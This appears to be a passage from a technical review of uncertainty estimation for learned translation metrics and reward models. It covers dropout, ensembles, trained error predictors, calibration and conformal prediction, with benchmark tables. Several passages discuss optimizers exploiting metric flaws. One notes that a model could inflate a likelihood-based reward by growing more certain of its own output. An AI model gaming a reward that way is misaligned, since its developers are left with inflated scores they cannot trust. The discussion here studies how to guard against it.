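Glushkova and colleagues compared dropout and ensembles with a baseline that gives every translation the same variance, equal to the metric's mean squared error on held-out data. They used the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the predicted distribution gives high probability to the human rating. On English–German direct assessments, dropout scored 1.330, the ensemble 1.364 and the baseline 1.337, so dropout made the human ratings about 0.7% more probable on average than the baseline did. The baseline beat both methods for Chinese to English and English to Inuktitut, and on editing effort (HTER) it did best in three of four language pairs.

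This result matters because a constant variance can't change a ranking, so it doesn't help an optimizer. A likelihood score depends mostly on whether the intervals have the right average width, so a method can do well on it without distinguishing reliable scores from unreliable ones. The error correlation tests that ability, so there is good reason to look at it first, even though its values are low.

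### More references

A reference-based metric can also be uncertain because it has only one human translation to compare with. When there are several references, UA-COMET scores the translation N times against each one and averages across references, which still leaves N scores. Glushkova and colleagues tested this on the English–German MQM data, which has two independent references, A and B, and a third, P, that rewords A as much as possible.

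| References | Correlation with human ratings | Average σ̂² | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three, at random | 0.402 | 0.825 | 0.355 |
| Two of the three, at random | 0.441 | 0.756 | 0.348 |
| All three | 0.455 | 0.702 | 0.351 |
| A only | 0.452 | 0.674 | 0.409 |
| P only | 0.391 | 0.783 | 0.275 |

Going from one random reference to all three makes the intervals about 8% narrower. Averaging reduces variance more or less automatically, but the scores also became more accurate, so at least some of the added confidence was justified. The correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error hardly changed, so the extra references did little to help identify which scores were wrong.

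Reference A alone did as well as all three together, and had the highest error correlation in the table. Someone who knows which reference is best should probably use that one, and average only when they don't know. Averaging has limited benefit for an optimizer, because all candidates share the same references.

### What makes the members of an ensemble differ

An identity from statistics shows what the spread of an ensemble can detect. For a translation with human rating q\*,

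(1/N) Σⱼ (q̂ⱼ − q\*)² = σ̂² + (μ̂ − q\*)²

The left-hand side is the members' average squared error. Averaging their scores removes the σ̂² part of this error and leaves (μ̂ − q\*)². Suppose five copies of a metric score a bad translation 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and the raters gave it 0.40. The average is too high by 0.40, but σ̂ is only 0.014, so a penalty would need a weight of about 28 to correct the score.

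Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, derive a similar split for models that predict text, call the two parts visible and invisible uncertainty, and measure how the visible part depends on how the ensemble members are made. Their numbers are only a rough guide for metrics, which score text instead of predicting it, but the design choices are the same.

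Developers usually create different ensemble members by changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models from scratch, varying the data order as well as the starting weights increased the spread by only about 4%. But developers rarely train metrics from scratch. UA-COMET's members all began with the same pretrained encoder, XLM-R, so a new seed changed the starting weights only in the layers on top of it.

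Shared training of this kind reduces the spread a great deal. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one model part of the way and then continued it several times with the remaining data in different orders. If *f* is the fraction of training that the members share, the share of the spread that they lose compared with fully independent models is about

0.857 × f^0.445

Ensemble members that share only the first 0.5% of training lose about 8% of the spread, so a different data order alone can produce most of it. Members that share half of their training lose 63%, and those that share 90% lose 82%. Spread here behaves like a variance, so a 63% loss reduces the standard deviation by about 39%. Pretraining makes up nearly all the training a metric's encoder receives, so metric ensembles that share a pretrained encoder are at the high-loss end of this range. The exact loss may differ because learning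 to predict ratings is a new task rather than a continuation of pretraining.

If the spread shrank by the same factor for every text, a larger λ would restore the penalty exactly. But when the shared encoder causes all members to make the same error, σ̂ is close to zero, and no λ of reasonable size can make up for that.

Developers can also vary the data. In bootstrapping, each member trains on its own random resample of the examples, or on the same examples with its own random weighting of them. *POETS* (2026), which concerns ensembles of text-generating models rather than scorers, found that bootstrapping was needed to keep the members diverse. However, each member learns from less varied data and may be slightly less accurate.

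Full ensembles of large reward models take a lot of storage and computation, so some designs share most of the network among the members. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that, for a reward model built on Google's Gemma-2B-IT, ten separate copies need about 90 GB of storage, while ten scoring heads on one frozen base need 9.34 GB. The shared design also produces all ten scores in a single pass. Each head has 2,048 trainable parameters, and all ten use the same internal representation, so none can distinguish a good answer from a bad one if that representation doesn't.

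Ensembles of low-rank adapters (LoRA) have far fewer parameters to train than ensembles of full models, but their members are less diverse. Each large weight matrix W stays fixed, and each ensemble member learns its own small correction BA, where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. In the summarization and question-answering ensembles of *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the adapters amounted to 4.53% of the parameters of a small reward model and 1.25% of a 7-billion-parameter one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found two to four times less spread between adapters than between full copies that continued from the same checkpoint, and even very large adapters kept less than half the spread of full copies. *POETS* reports more diversity when the rank of the adapters, which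 sets their size, rises from 16 to 256.

Zhai and colleagues tried to restore diversity by adding a term to the training objective. They stack the A matrices of all members and reward a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the overall size of the entries. The nuclear norm is a practical stand-in for rank, and if all members had the same A, the stacked matrix would have no higher rank than a single one. With five members on the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the averaged reward rose from 0.710 to 0.720 and its calibration error fell from 0.496 to 0.485. Neither figure improved on the small model. Both measures use only the average reward, so they don't test the spread. A more relevant plot tracks the spread during reinforcement learning. Without the extra term, uncertainty rose sharply early on and then no longer distinguished good outputs from overoptimized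 ones, whereas with the term it rose gradually.

Forcing members apart may not help, because different A matrices can still produce similar scores on the texts that matter. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a more direct penalty that rewarded different predictions. It increased the spread but also made the individual members worse, which largely cancelled the gain, and they call the penalty "pointless". For a conservative score, the extra disagreement is useful only if it appears on texts that the ensemble overrates.

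Reward models learn only from differences between answers, so each ensemble member's scores can shift by a constant without affecting its training loss. The standard deviation across members then includes these meaningless offsets. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, counters this with a training term that keeps rewards centred on zero. Another term keeps each scoring head near its random starting point to preserve diversity. Translation metrics that learn from absolute ratings don't need the centring.

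*RewardUQ* compared ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout, and a single head paired with a statistical estimate of its uncertainty. It ranked them by how often they were confidently right rather than confidently wrong about which answer people preferred. No method was best in every case, and the base model's size and earlier training mattered more than the method. Ensembles of heads did well on a base model already tuned to predict preferences, but on a general-purpose one they did worse than dropout and ensembles of adapters, which also adjust the layers below the head. The comparison used fixed benchmark answers, so it does not show which method is most reliable once a system optimizes against the score.

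## Training a metric to predict its own error

Dropout and ensembles measure how much a metric's scores vary, so their users have to assume that the scores vary most where the metric is wrong. Developers of learned metrics already have many human ratings, so they can instead compute the metric's error on each rated translation and train a network to predict it. An error estimate then takes one or two passes through the network, compared with up to 100 for dropout.

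Researchers have built four versions of this idea for COMET. They differ in whether the network learns from single ratings, disagreement among raters, or the errors of a finished metric.

### Learning a variance along with the score

Ordinary squared-error training treats every human rating as equally reliable. Zerva and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit translation, because annotators disagree more about complex sentences that need background knowledge, and references for such sentences contain more mistakes. Their first design is heteroscedastic regression ("heteroscedastic" means that the amount of noise varies from case to case). The network outputs a score μ̂ and the logarithm of a variance σ̂², and the loss for a human rating q\* is

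L = (q\* − μ̂)² / (2σ̂²) + ½ log σ̂²

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the rating under a normal distribution with mean μ̂ and variance σ̂². Suppose a score is off by 0.4:

| σ̂ | Error term | Log term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.00 | −2.30 | 5.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.92 | −0.42 |
| 1.6 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

A variance that is too small makes the error term very large, and one that is too large raises the log term. Setting the derivative with respect to σ̂² to zero gives a minimum at σ̂² = (q\* − μ̂)². A σ̂ four times too small increases the loss far more than one four times too large, so training discourages overconfidence.

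Most translations have a single rating, so the training data rarely shows how much ratings of the same text vary. Instead, the network learns which kinds of text tend to have large errors, and for each kind the best σ̂² is the average squared error. This works only if the network doesn't memorize its training examples. If μ̂ matches a rating exactly, the error term is zero, and the loss falls without limit as σ̂² approaches zero.

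The predicted variance also affects how the network learns its scores. The derivative of the loss with respect to μ̂ is (μ̂ − q\*)/σ̂², so for the same error, an example with σ̂ = 0.4 produces a gradient one sixteenth as large as one with σ̂ = 0.1. This is useful if the rating is unreliable, but if the text is merely unusual, the network may learn too little from it.

Zerva and colleagues treat σ̂² as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. To add epistemic uncertainty, they run the trained network M times with dropout and sum two parts:

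total variance = variance of the M scores + average of the M predicted variances

If three passes give scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and variances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the variance of the scores is about 0.007 and the mean of the variances is 0.020. The total variance is therefore about 0.027, and σ̂ is about 0.16. The same calculation works with an ensemble.

### Learning from disagreement among raters

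When several people have rated the same translation, their disagreement shows the noise directly. Zerva and colleagues' second design summarizes the ratings by their mean μ\* and variance σ\*², and trains the network to match that distribution. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For two normal distributions it is

L = ((μ\* − μ̂)² + σ\*²) / (2σ̂²) + ½ log(σ̂²/σ\*²) − ½

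The best predicted variance is now σ̂² = σ\*² + (μ\* − μ̂)², the raters' variance plus the squared error of the score. If the raters average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20 and the network predicts 0.50, the best σ̂ is about 0.22. As the raters' variance goes to zero, the loss becomes that of heteroscedastic regression, apart from a term the network can't change.

The main obstacle is a lack of data on disagreement. The WMT direct assessments contain none, so Zerva and colleagues could train this version only on the much smaller set of 2020 MQM ratings. More broadly, *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) notes that work on predicting disagreement from a text's features is relatively scarce.

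Rater disagreement also does not always reveal the errors that an optimizer exploits. Raters would probably agree that a translation written out twice is bad, so a network that has learned to predict where raters disagree would likely assign it low uncertainty.

### Learning from errors on unseen translations

Both of these designs learn the score and the variance from the same examples. A network fits its training examples more closely than new text, so errors on those examples are too small. Direct uncertainty prediction avoids this with two models and two separate sets of ratings:

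1. Train an ordinary COMET model on the first set.
2. Score the second set, which the model has never seen, and record the absolute errors ε\* = |q̂ − q\*|.
3. Train a second model to predict ε\* from the source, the translation, the reference and the first model's score q̂.

Zerva and colleagues train the second model with nearly the same loss as before, where ε̂ is the predicted error:

L = (ε\*)² / (2ε̂²) + ½ log ε̂²

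Here the score is fixed, so only the predicted error can change. The exact loss made little difference. In the same test, the error correlation was 0.112 with this loss and 0.104 and 0.108 with two simpler squared losses. Starting the second model from the first model's weights slightly raised the error correlation in the main experiments, from 0.177 to 0.182.

The recorded errors can come from any source, including noisy ratings, bad references and gaps in what the metric has learned, so direct prediction estimates total uncertainty. It is still the only one of the four designs whose training target includes the metric's failures on new text. It requires a second pass for every score and a second set of ratings that could otherwise have been used to improve the metric itself.

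### Two outputs from one network

Zouhar and colleagues wanted an error estimate without the second pass. Their Instant Confidence COMET is a quality estimation metric with two outputs, a score ŷ and a predicted absolute error ê. With y as the human rating, the loss is

L = (y − ŷ)² + β(|y − ŷ| − ê)²

The first term trains the score, and the second, weighted by β, trains the error estimate. In the second term, ŷ is held constant, so the gradient flows only through ê.

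Without this restriction, the network could improve its error estimates by making its scores worse. Suppose the human rating is 80, the score is 78 and the predicted error is 10, while the actual error is 2. The second term can shrink if ê falls towards 2 or if ŷ moves away from 80 until the error is nearer 10. With β = 1, the second term would push the score down four times as hard as the first term pulls it up, and if ê stayed at 10, the total loss would be lowest at an error of 5. Blocking the gradient means that the second term can change only ê. Heteroscedastic regression needs no such block, because its loss always pulls the score towards the human rating and the variance only changes how strongly.

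The block doesn't isolate the score completely, because training the error estimate still changes the encoder that both outputs share. When Zouhar and colleagues varied β from 0.25 to 1.5, the correlation with human scores ranged from 0.309 to 0.330, compared with 0.327 for an ordinary metric. They trained each setting only once, so some of this range may be due to chance.

The designs' outputs aren't interchangeable in a lower confidence bound. A network trained with a squared loss on absolute errors learns to predict their mean, while one trained with the variance losses above learns to predict a root mean square. For normally distributed errors, σ = ê√(π/2), or about 1.25ê, so a penalty weight of 1 on σ̂ corresponds to about 1.25 on ê.

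### The 2022 comparison

Zerva and colleagues compared their designs with dropout and ensembles on the WMT20 direct assessments, which cover 16 language pairs, and the WMT21 MQM ratings, which cover three. The table gives error correlations and each method's correlation with human ratings.

| Method | DA: error correlation | DA: human correlation | MQM: error correlation | MQM: human correlation |
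|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 100 passes | 0.106 | 0.443 | 0.179 | 0.460 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.134 | 0.460 | 0.128 | 0.479 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 0.177 | 0.444 | 0.307 | 0.445 |
| Regression plus dropout | 0.254 | 0.429 | 0.311 | 0.445 |
| KL divergence | – | – | 0.296 | 0.443 |
| Direct prediction | 0.182 | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.377 |

The trained designs predict errors better than dropout and ensembles on both sets. On the MQM ratings, the best designs come close to 0.36, the value that perfect knowledge of σ would give if σ varied by 30% from text to text.

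The direct-assessment figure for heteroscedastic regression is doubtful because its table row probably describes the wrong model. All five numbers that Zerva and colleagues report in that row are identical to those in their appendix for a variant of *direct prediction* whose two models share no parameters. The reported correlation with human ratings also equals plain COMET's in all 16 language pairs, which would be very strange for a method that changes how the metric learns its scores.

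If so, the rise from 0.177 to 0.254 doesn't measure what dropout adds to regression. The MQM results don't have this problem, and in them the 100 dropout passes raised the error correlation only from 0.307 to 0.311, a small gain for a hundredfold increase in scoring computation.

The direct-assessment average also combines very different results across languages. Direct prediction reached 0.722 for English to Chinese but averaged only 0.089 on translations into English, where regression plus dropout did best with 0.176. Direct prediction also had a data advantage, because its second model learned from part of the WMT20 ratings, while the other methods used those ratings only to rescale their variances.

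For direct prediction, the 2020 MQM ratings were used to train the second model instead of the first, so its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.377 on the MQM data, against 0.443 or more for every other method. A developer with few ratings has to decide whether better scores or better error estimates will improve the optimizer's choices more.

The trained designs also need training data with the same kind of ratings they will be tested on. When Zerva and colleagues skipped the extra training on MQM data and tested the direct-assessment models on MQM ratings, performance fell significantly for all methods except dropout and ensembles. A network trained to predict a metric's errors on one kind of rating may be of little help with another.

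### Detecting a poor reference

Heteroscedastic regression and KL divergence should be good at detecting noisy data, and Zerva and colleagues tested this with bad references. Their English–German data had four references for each sentence, and a human annotator had marked the errors in each one. They used the best and worst references for each sentence, keeping only sentences where the two differed by at least 10 MQM points, equivalent to two major errors. They scored the same translation once with each reference and counted how often the better reference gave the lower uncertainty. If uncertainty were unrelated to reference quality, this would happen about half the time.

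Heteroscedastic regression and KL divergence picked the better reference much more often than dropout, ensembles or direct prediction, and adding dropout to heteroscedastic regression improved it slightly. In the paper's example of the bill on questioning powers, the first two methods gave the excellent translation a higher uncertainty with the faulty reference than with the good one, while dropout did the opposite.

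A metric seems to need the source sentence to detect a wrong reference. Zerva and colleagues repeated their main comparison with BLEURT, a learned metric that uses only the translation and the reference. Heteroscedastic regression had an error correlation of 0.285, no better than dropout's 0.287, while direct prediction reached 0.374. They suggest that the regression can't easily detect noisy input from the reference alone.

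Spotting a bad reference helps little in ordinary selection, but it could help in MBR decoding, where some of the machine-translated references are bad. A system could give less weight to comparisons with high predicted variance, although Zerva and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why dropout came first in 2025

Zouhar and colleagues compared three of the methods on the WMT23 ratings and got a different order:

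| Method | Passes per score | Human correlation | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary metric | 1 | 0.327 | – |
| Instant Confidence, β = 0.75 | 1 | 0.326 | 0.228 |
| Direct prediction, seeing the score | 2 | 0.327 | 0.216 |
| Direct prediction, not seeing the score | 2 | 0.327 | 0.135 |
| Dropout for score and uncertainty | 100 | 0.281 | 0.333 |
| Dropout for uncertainty only | 100 | 0.327 | 0.134 |

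Dropout's lead disappears when the ordinary score replaces the dropout average, probably because dropout itself shifts the score. The average of the dropout passes is q̂ + d, where q̂ is the ordinary score and d is the shift that dropout causes, so the error of this average is q\* − q̂ − d. If a text's score depends heavily on a few units of the network, switching units off will probably cause both a wide spread and a large shift. The spread then predicts the size of d, which is part of the error of the dropout average but not of the ordinary score.

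The other figures fit this account. Going from two passes to 50 averages out more random noise, and it raised the correlation with human judgments from 0.210 to 0.279. Another 50 passes raised it only to 0.281, so most of the remaining gap to 0.327 is probably a shift that averaging does not remove. In the 2022 comparison, dropout hardly affected accuracy (0.443 against 0.444), and its error correlation was low.

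So the two comparisons are more consistent than they seem. For a penalty on the *ordinary* score, Instant Confidence and direct prediction beat dropout in 2025, as the trained designs had in 2022. Dropout can also be used for both the score and the penalty. This gives better error estimates but a worse score, and neither paper tested which combination leads to better choices.

The two rows for direct prediction show how much the second model improves when it receives the first model's score as input. It can then compare that score with its own estimate of the translation's quality. But some of the improvement may not help an optimizer. If low scores tend to be less accurate than high ones, the second model can improve simply by predicting larger errors for lower scores. A penalty based on those predictions would lower the low scores further without changing the ranking.

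Heteroscedastic regression is missing from the 2025 table because Zouhar and colleagues couldn't reproduce it. Their attempt had a human correlation of 0.247 and an error correlation of 0.206. They attribute the failure to their attempt, which used a much later version of the COMET code, rather than to the method. Recreating the 2022 results will probably take some work.

Instant Confidence identifies the extremes even though its error correlation is only 0.228. Zouhar and colleagues sorted the test translations into 100 groups by predicted error. Average actual error rose with predicted error and exceeded 20 points in the least confident group. That might be enough for an optimizer that only needs to avoid the least reliable scores.

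### A worse metric has more predictable errors

Zouhar and colleagues also raise a problem with comparing error correlations, because the errors of a worse metric may be easier to predict. For example, if a metric gave every translation the same score, its errors would reflect all the differences in quality, and a second model could predict many of those errors just by recognizing very good and very bad translations.

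The tests that Zerva and colleagues ran on three metrics, using direct assessments, show the same pattern:

| Metric | Human correlation | Error correlation: dropout | Error correlation: direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.192 | 0.287 | 0.374 |
| COMET | 0.444 | 0.106 | 0.182 |
| UniTE | 0.460 | 0.041 | 0.100 |

Three metrics are too few to establish a rule, and BLEURT and UniTE ran with untuned settings. Still, BLEURT has by far the highest error correlations and the least reliable scores, so high error correlations are not a good reason to choose a metric as a target. Direct prediction beat dropout on all three metrics, which is better evidence for the method than any single correlation.

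### Predicting the errors of language model judges

Large language models now also judge translations and other text. Users often can't access the model's internal layers, so they can't add an output or switch on dropout. Direct prediction still works, because the second model needs only the text, the judge's score and some human scores to learn from.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses this approach for tasks such as summarization. It rescales all scores to the range 0 to 1 and labels a judge's score "good" if it is within a chosen tolerance τ of the human score. It then trains a set of decision trees for each combination of judge, task and quality criterion to predict the probability that a score is good.

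This predicts whether the judge will be close to the human score, and not by how much it will miss. If errors are normal with mean zero, a probability *p* can still be turned into a standard deviation:

σ = τ / Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)

With a tolerance of 0.10, a 68% probability of falling within it gives a σ of about 0.10, and a 38% probability gives about 0.20. A lower confidence bound could use these values, although a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish errors just outside the tolerance from much larger ones.

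A less demanding option is to ask the judge how confident it is. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) compares this stated confidence with a trained estimator, for judges that choose the better of two answers. It scores both by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when confidence perfectly separates reliable judgements from unreliable ones. Across four datasets, the reported AUROC was 0.52 to 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.64 to 0.71 for the trained estimator. The estimator needs only a small training set, but it is specific to one judge and one dataset.

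In *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, Wu and Monz (2025) take the probability that a language model gives to a translation, adjust it to fit quality better, and use the result as the quality score. This score sometimes beat CometKiwi, which had learned from human ratings. But it reflects the translation model's uncertainty, not the metric's, and Wu and Monz found that it is disproportionately high for the model's own translations. It would be risky as a training reward, because a model could raise its score just by becoming more certain of whatever it already writes.

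Smaller trained metrics remain competitive for choosing among translations, which depends on scores for individual segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at comparing whole translation systems, while reference-based baseline metrics did better on individual segments. The stated goal of the 2026 task is again a numerical quality score for each segment (WMT, 2026), so the competition itself gives developers little reason to add an error estimate.

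### Choosing a method

For someone who can't train a model and needs a quality estimation metric, the simplest choice is *COMET-instant-confidence*, the released version of Instant Confidence. It needs one pass per score, but it runs only on a separate version of the COMET code, incompatible with the original. Its second output estimates an error, so a higher value means a less reliable score. Dropout is the fallback for any other metric whose network is accessible. The dropout average is then a sensible score to use, after checking on some human ratings that it isn't much less accurate than the ordinary score.

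If there are enough ratings and computing power to train one network, the choice of method depends on whether there are references. Instant Confidence suits quality estimation, especially in reinforcement learning, which needs so many scores that even a second pass for each would add a lot of computation. If the metric uses references and some of them may be bad, heteroscedastic regression is probably better, provided the metric also takes the source as input. KL divergence is worth trying when several people have rated each translation. It did best of all methods on the English–German MQM ratings, with an error correlation of 0.251, despite having much less training data.

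All of these designs learn from errors on ordinary translations, so their error predictions are unreliable for kinds of text that raters have never scored. The spread of an ensemble's scores gives some independent evidence and can be added to the predicted variance, but this takes about five times the compute.

Direct prediction has a clear advantage when the main concern is that the optimizer will exploit new flaws in the metric, because its second set of ratings can be collected on any translations. A developer can run the optimizer, pay annotators to rate a sample of the translations it favours, and train the second model on the metric's errors on that sample. Zerva and colleagues used ordinary WMT translations, so this benefit is untested.

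A developer with such ratings can benefit from checking the sign of the metric's errors before predicting their size. If the metric overrates nearly all of the rated translations, retraining it on the new ratings corrects the scores directly, without also penalizing underrated translations. With either approach, the developer will need fresh ratings once further optimization has changed the system's translations.

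## Calibrating the uncertainty and testing it

Dropout, ensembles and trained error predictors all produce a σ̂ for each translation, but none guarantees that it is the right size. Before subtracting σ̂ from a score, a developer should check its size on rated translations. The developer should also check whether σ̂ is still the right size for the translations that an optimizer selects, and whether it distinguishes overrated candidates from the others. Researchers have standard measures for the first check but very few results on the other two.

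### Calibration error, sharpness and likelihood

A mean μ̂ and a standard deviation σ̂ define an interval at any level of confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence γ and the share of human ratings inside the intervals:

calibration error = (1/M) Σ |coverage(γ) − γ|

Glushkova and colleagues average over M = 100 confidence levels, but four are enough for a small example. Suppose ten translations have human ratings, and the distances between each translation's rating and score, divided by its σ̂, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.0.

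| Stated confidence | Interval | Ratings inside | Gap | Ratings inside if every σ̂ is 1.5 times larger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±0.67σ̂ | 3 of 10 | 0.20 | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| 80% | ±1.28σ̂ | 6 of 10 | 0.20 | 8 of 10 | 0 |
| 90% | ±1.64σ̂ | 7 of 10 | 0.20 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| 95% | ±1.96σ̂ | 8 of 10 | 0.15 | 9 of 10 | 0.05 |

Multiplying every σ̂ by 1.5 widens the intervals by half and lowers the calibration error from 0.19 to about 0.01. This has the same effect on a lower confidence bound as multiplying λ by 1.5, so a developer who tunes λ would get the same ranking either way. Calibration does make λ interpretable, since a weight of 1.64 then corresponds to a known risk that the true score falls below the bound.

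Calibration error also counts a rating just outside the interval the same as one far below it, although the second kind causes the harm when an optimizer finds the output that received it.

Sharpness is the average predicted variance σ̂². Lower is better if the intervals are calibrated, because a narrow interval that contains the rating is more informative than a wide one. Sharpness alone rewards overconfidence, because a method that set σ̂ to zero for every translation would get a perfect value.

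Negative log-likelihood is the loss from heteroscedastic regression plus a constant, averaged over the test translations. It grows with the square of the error, so it reflects large errors. But it depends on the accuracy of the scores as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates. On the English–Czech direct assessments, the ensemble of Glushkova and colleagues had a lower, and therefore better, negative log-likelihood than dropout (1.100 against 1.163) despite a lower error correlation, probably because its scores were more accurate.

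The measures can disagree sharply. These are the results of Zerva and colleagues for English to Russian on news, with MQM ratings:

| Method | Calibration error | Average σ̂² | Negative log-likelihood | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 0.053 | 0.338 | 2.217 | – |
| Dropout | 0.039 | 0.243 | 1.944 | 0.136 |
| Ensemble | 0.052 | 0.100 | 3.803 | 0.144 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 0.059 | 0.104 | 3.317 | 0.308 |
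| Direct prediction | 0.029 | 0.608 | 1.783 | 0.260 |

Heteroscedastic regression has the worst calibration error, but its σ̂ has the highest correlation with the actual error. Its intervals are too narrow for the largest errors. A larger λ can correct this, but it can't correct a σ̂ that is unrelated to the error. The ensemble has almost the same calibration error as the constant variance, but a far worse likelihood. Most MQM errors are probably small and a few very large, so narrow intervals fit most of them and fail badly on the rest.

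### Rescaling the variance

The raw variance from dropout or an ensemble depends on incidental choices, such as the dropout rate and the number of passes. Glushkova and colleagues correct it with a linear formula:

σ² → ασ² + β

They choose α and β to minimize calibration error on held-out human ratings. They split the rated translations into five parts that shared no documents, fitted the formula on four and tested it on the fifth. After rescaling, the calibration error on English–German direct assessments was 0.014 for dropout and 0.023 for the ensemble. The baseline with one fixed variance had an error of 0.079.

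That comparison somewhat favors the two methods, because Glushkova and colleagues fitted the methods' variances to minimize calibration error but chose the baseline's variance to minimize negative log-likelihood. The formula gives a constant variance when α = 0, so the baseline could have been fitted the same way, and it would then have come closer to the two methods.

Adding β to the variance changes how the penalty acts, unlike plain multiplication. If two candidates have σ̂ of 0.05 and 0.15, setting α = 1 and β = 0.02 changes these to 0.15 and 0.21, so the difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. The order stays the same as long as α is positive, but the same λ separates the candidates less. A developer should therefore fit the rescaling before choosing λ.

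### Conformal prediction

Rescaling still assumes normal errors. Conformal prediction drops that assumption and gets the width of the interval from the sizes of past errors. Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, applied it to translation metrics. With a target of 90% coverage, the procedure is:

1. Take n rated translations that the metric has not trained on.
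2. For each one, divide the absolute error by the uncertainty: s = |q\* − μ̂| / σ̂.
3. Sort these ratios and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it t.
4. For a new translation, use the interval from μ̂ − tσ̂ to μ̂ + tσ̂.

With the ten ratios from the example above, 0.9 × 11 is 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so t is the tenth ratio, 3.0. The 90% interval becomes μ̂ ± 3.0σ̂ instead of μ̂ ± 1.64σ̂.

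If the new translation is of the same kind as the held-out ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined order. The ratio therefore falls at or below t with a probability between 90% and 90% plus 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 ratings, coverage lies between 90% and 90.1%. This guarantee holds even when σ̂ is poor, but the intervals are then too wide to be useful.

The condition "no different in kind" is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the held-out translations together with the new one must not change the probability of any outcome. Giovannotti (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, shows that ordinary data can easily violate this condition. He mixed the official training and test sets for quality estimation in six language pairs and split them again at random, which gave a calibration error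 of at most 2%. Without the shuffling, the error was higher, even though both sets came from the same competition.

Giovannotti also keeps the sign of the error, which suits a lower confidence bound. To guard only against overrating, one can sort (μ̂ − q\*)/σ̂ instead of its absolute value and subtract the resulting multiple of σ̂ from μ̂. The true rating then falls below the bound at most 10% of the time, again assuming the translations are exchangeable.

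### Coverage across languages and quality levels

Zerva and Martins tested COMET on the 2020 direct assessments, with a target coverage of 90%. The last column shows the factor by which conformal prediction had to widen each method's original 90% intervals.

| Method | Original coverage | After rescaling | Conformal | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 24% | 67% | 90% | 8.08 |
| Ensemble | 29% | 66% | 91% | 6.99 |
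| Heteroscedastic regression | 82% | 68% | 90% | 1.28 |
| Direct prediction | 86% | 66% | 90% | 1.11 |

Rescaling made the two trained methods worse at the 90% level, because it minimizes the average gap between stated confidence and coverage over all levels. It also seems to have worked less well here than in the earlier experiments. Coverage can't fall as the stated confidence rises, so 67% coverage at the 90% level implies a calibration error of at least 0.027, about twice the 0.014 for English–German. This may be because Zerva and Martins drew a single calibration set from all 16 language pairs.

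The widening factor is a risky way to choose between methods, although Zerva and Martins suggest it because a low factor tended to go with a high error correlation. In their BLEURT results, dropout needed a factor of 38.72 and heteroscedastic regression only 1.31, but the two methods had nearly the same error correlation (0.29 and 0.28). The factor mostly measures whether σ̂ has the right size, which λ can adjust.

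The guarantee also holds only on average over all translations. With conformal intervals based on dropout, coverage was between 95% and 98% for translations out of English but fell to 81% for Tamil to English. It dropped below 50% for translations whose predicted quality was more than 1.5 standard deviations below average. Coverage was also too low where dropout gave a small σ̂. This last failure matters most for a conservative score, because candidates with a small σ̂ receive little penalty.

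Zerva and Martins corrected the imbalances by computing a separate t for each group. With one t per language pair, coverage was between 88% and 92% for every pair and method. For predicted quality and uncertainty, they sorted the calibration translations, divided them into bins of about 100 and computed t for each bin, which largely removed the drops in coverage. A developer can do the same for any property that is known before a human rates the translation, if each group has enough ratings.

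### Coverage after selection

A candidate that wins a selection is not exchangeable with random translations, even if the same system wrote all of them. It won partly because its error was favourable. Suppose the errors are independent and normal and every σ̂ is exactly right, so that a 90% interval covers a random candidate 90% of the time. The interval of the highest-scoring candidate then has this coverage:

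| Candidates | All equally good | Quality varies as much as the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 86% | 88% |
| 10 | 60% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 44% |

In the middle column, the winner's interval contains its true quality only if none of the 100 candidates is overrated by more than 1.64σ. Each candidate has a 95% chance of staying within that limit, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The uncertainty estimates are perfect in both columns, so recalibrating them on random translations would not help. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns more generally that coverage can be far below the nominal rate for units selected as interesting.

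Statisticians have ways to restore it. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) computes the interval only from calibration examples that would have passed the same selection. When the highest-scoring candidate in a pool is selected, these are the rated translations that score above the pool's second-best candidate. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) aims instead to limit the expected share of selected items whose intervals don't contain the true value.

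The first method is hard to apply to best-of-N. With 1,000 rated translations and a pool of 100 candidates, only about 20 of the rated translations would typically score above the pool's second-highest candidate, which is just enough for a rough 90% interval. The candidates also share a source sentence, so they are not exchangeable with translations of many different sentences. For example, all the candidates for an easy sentence can have high scores.

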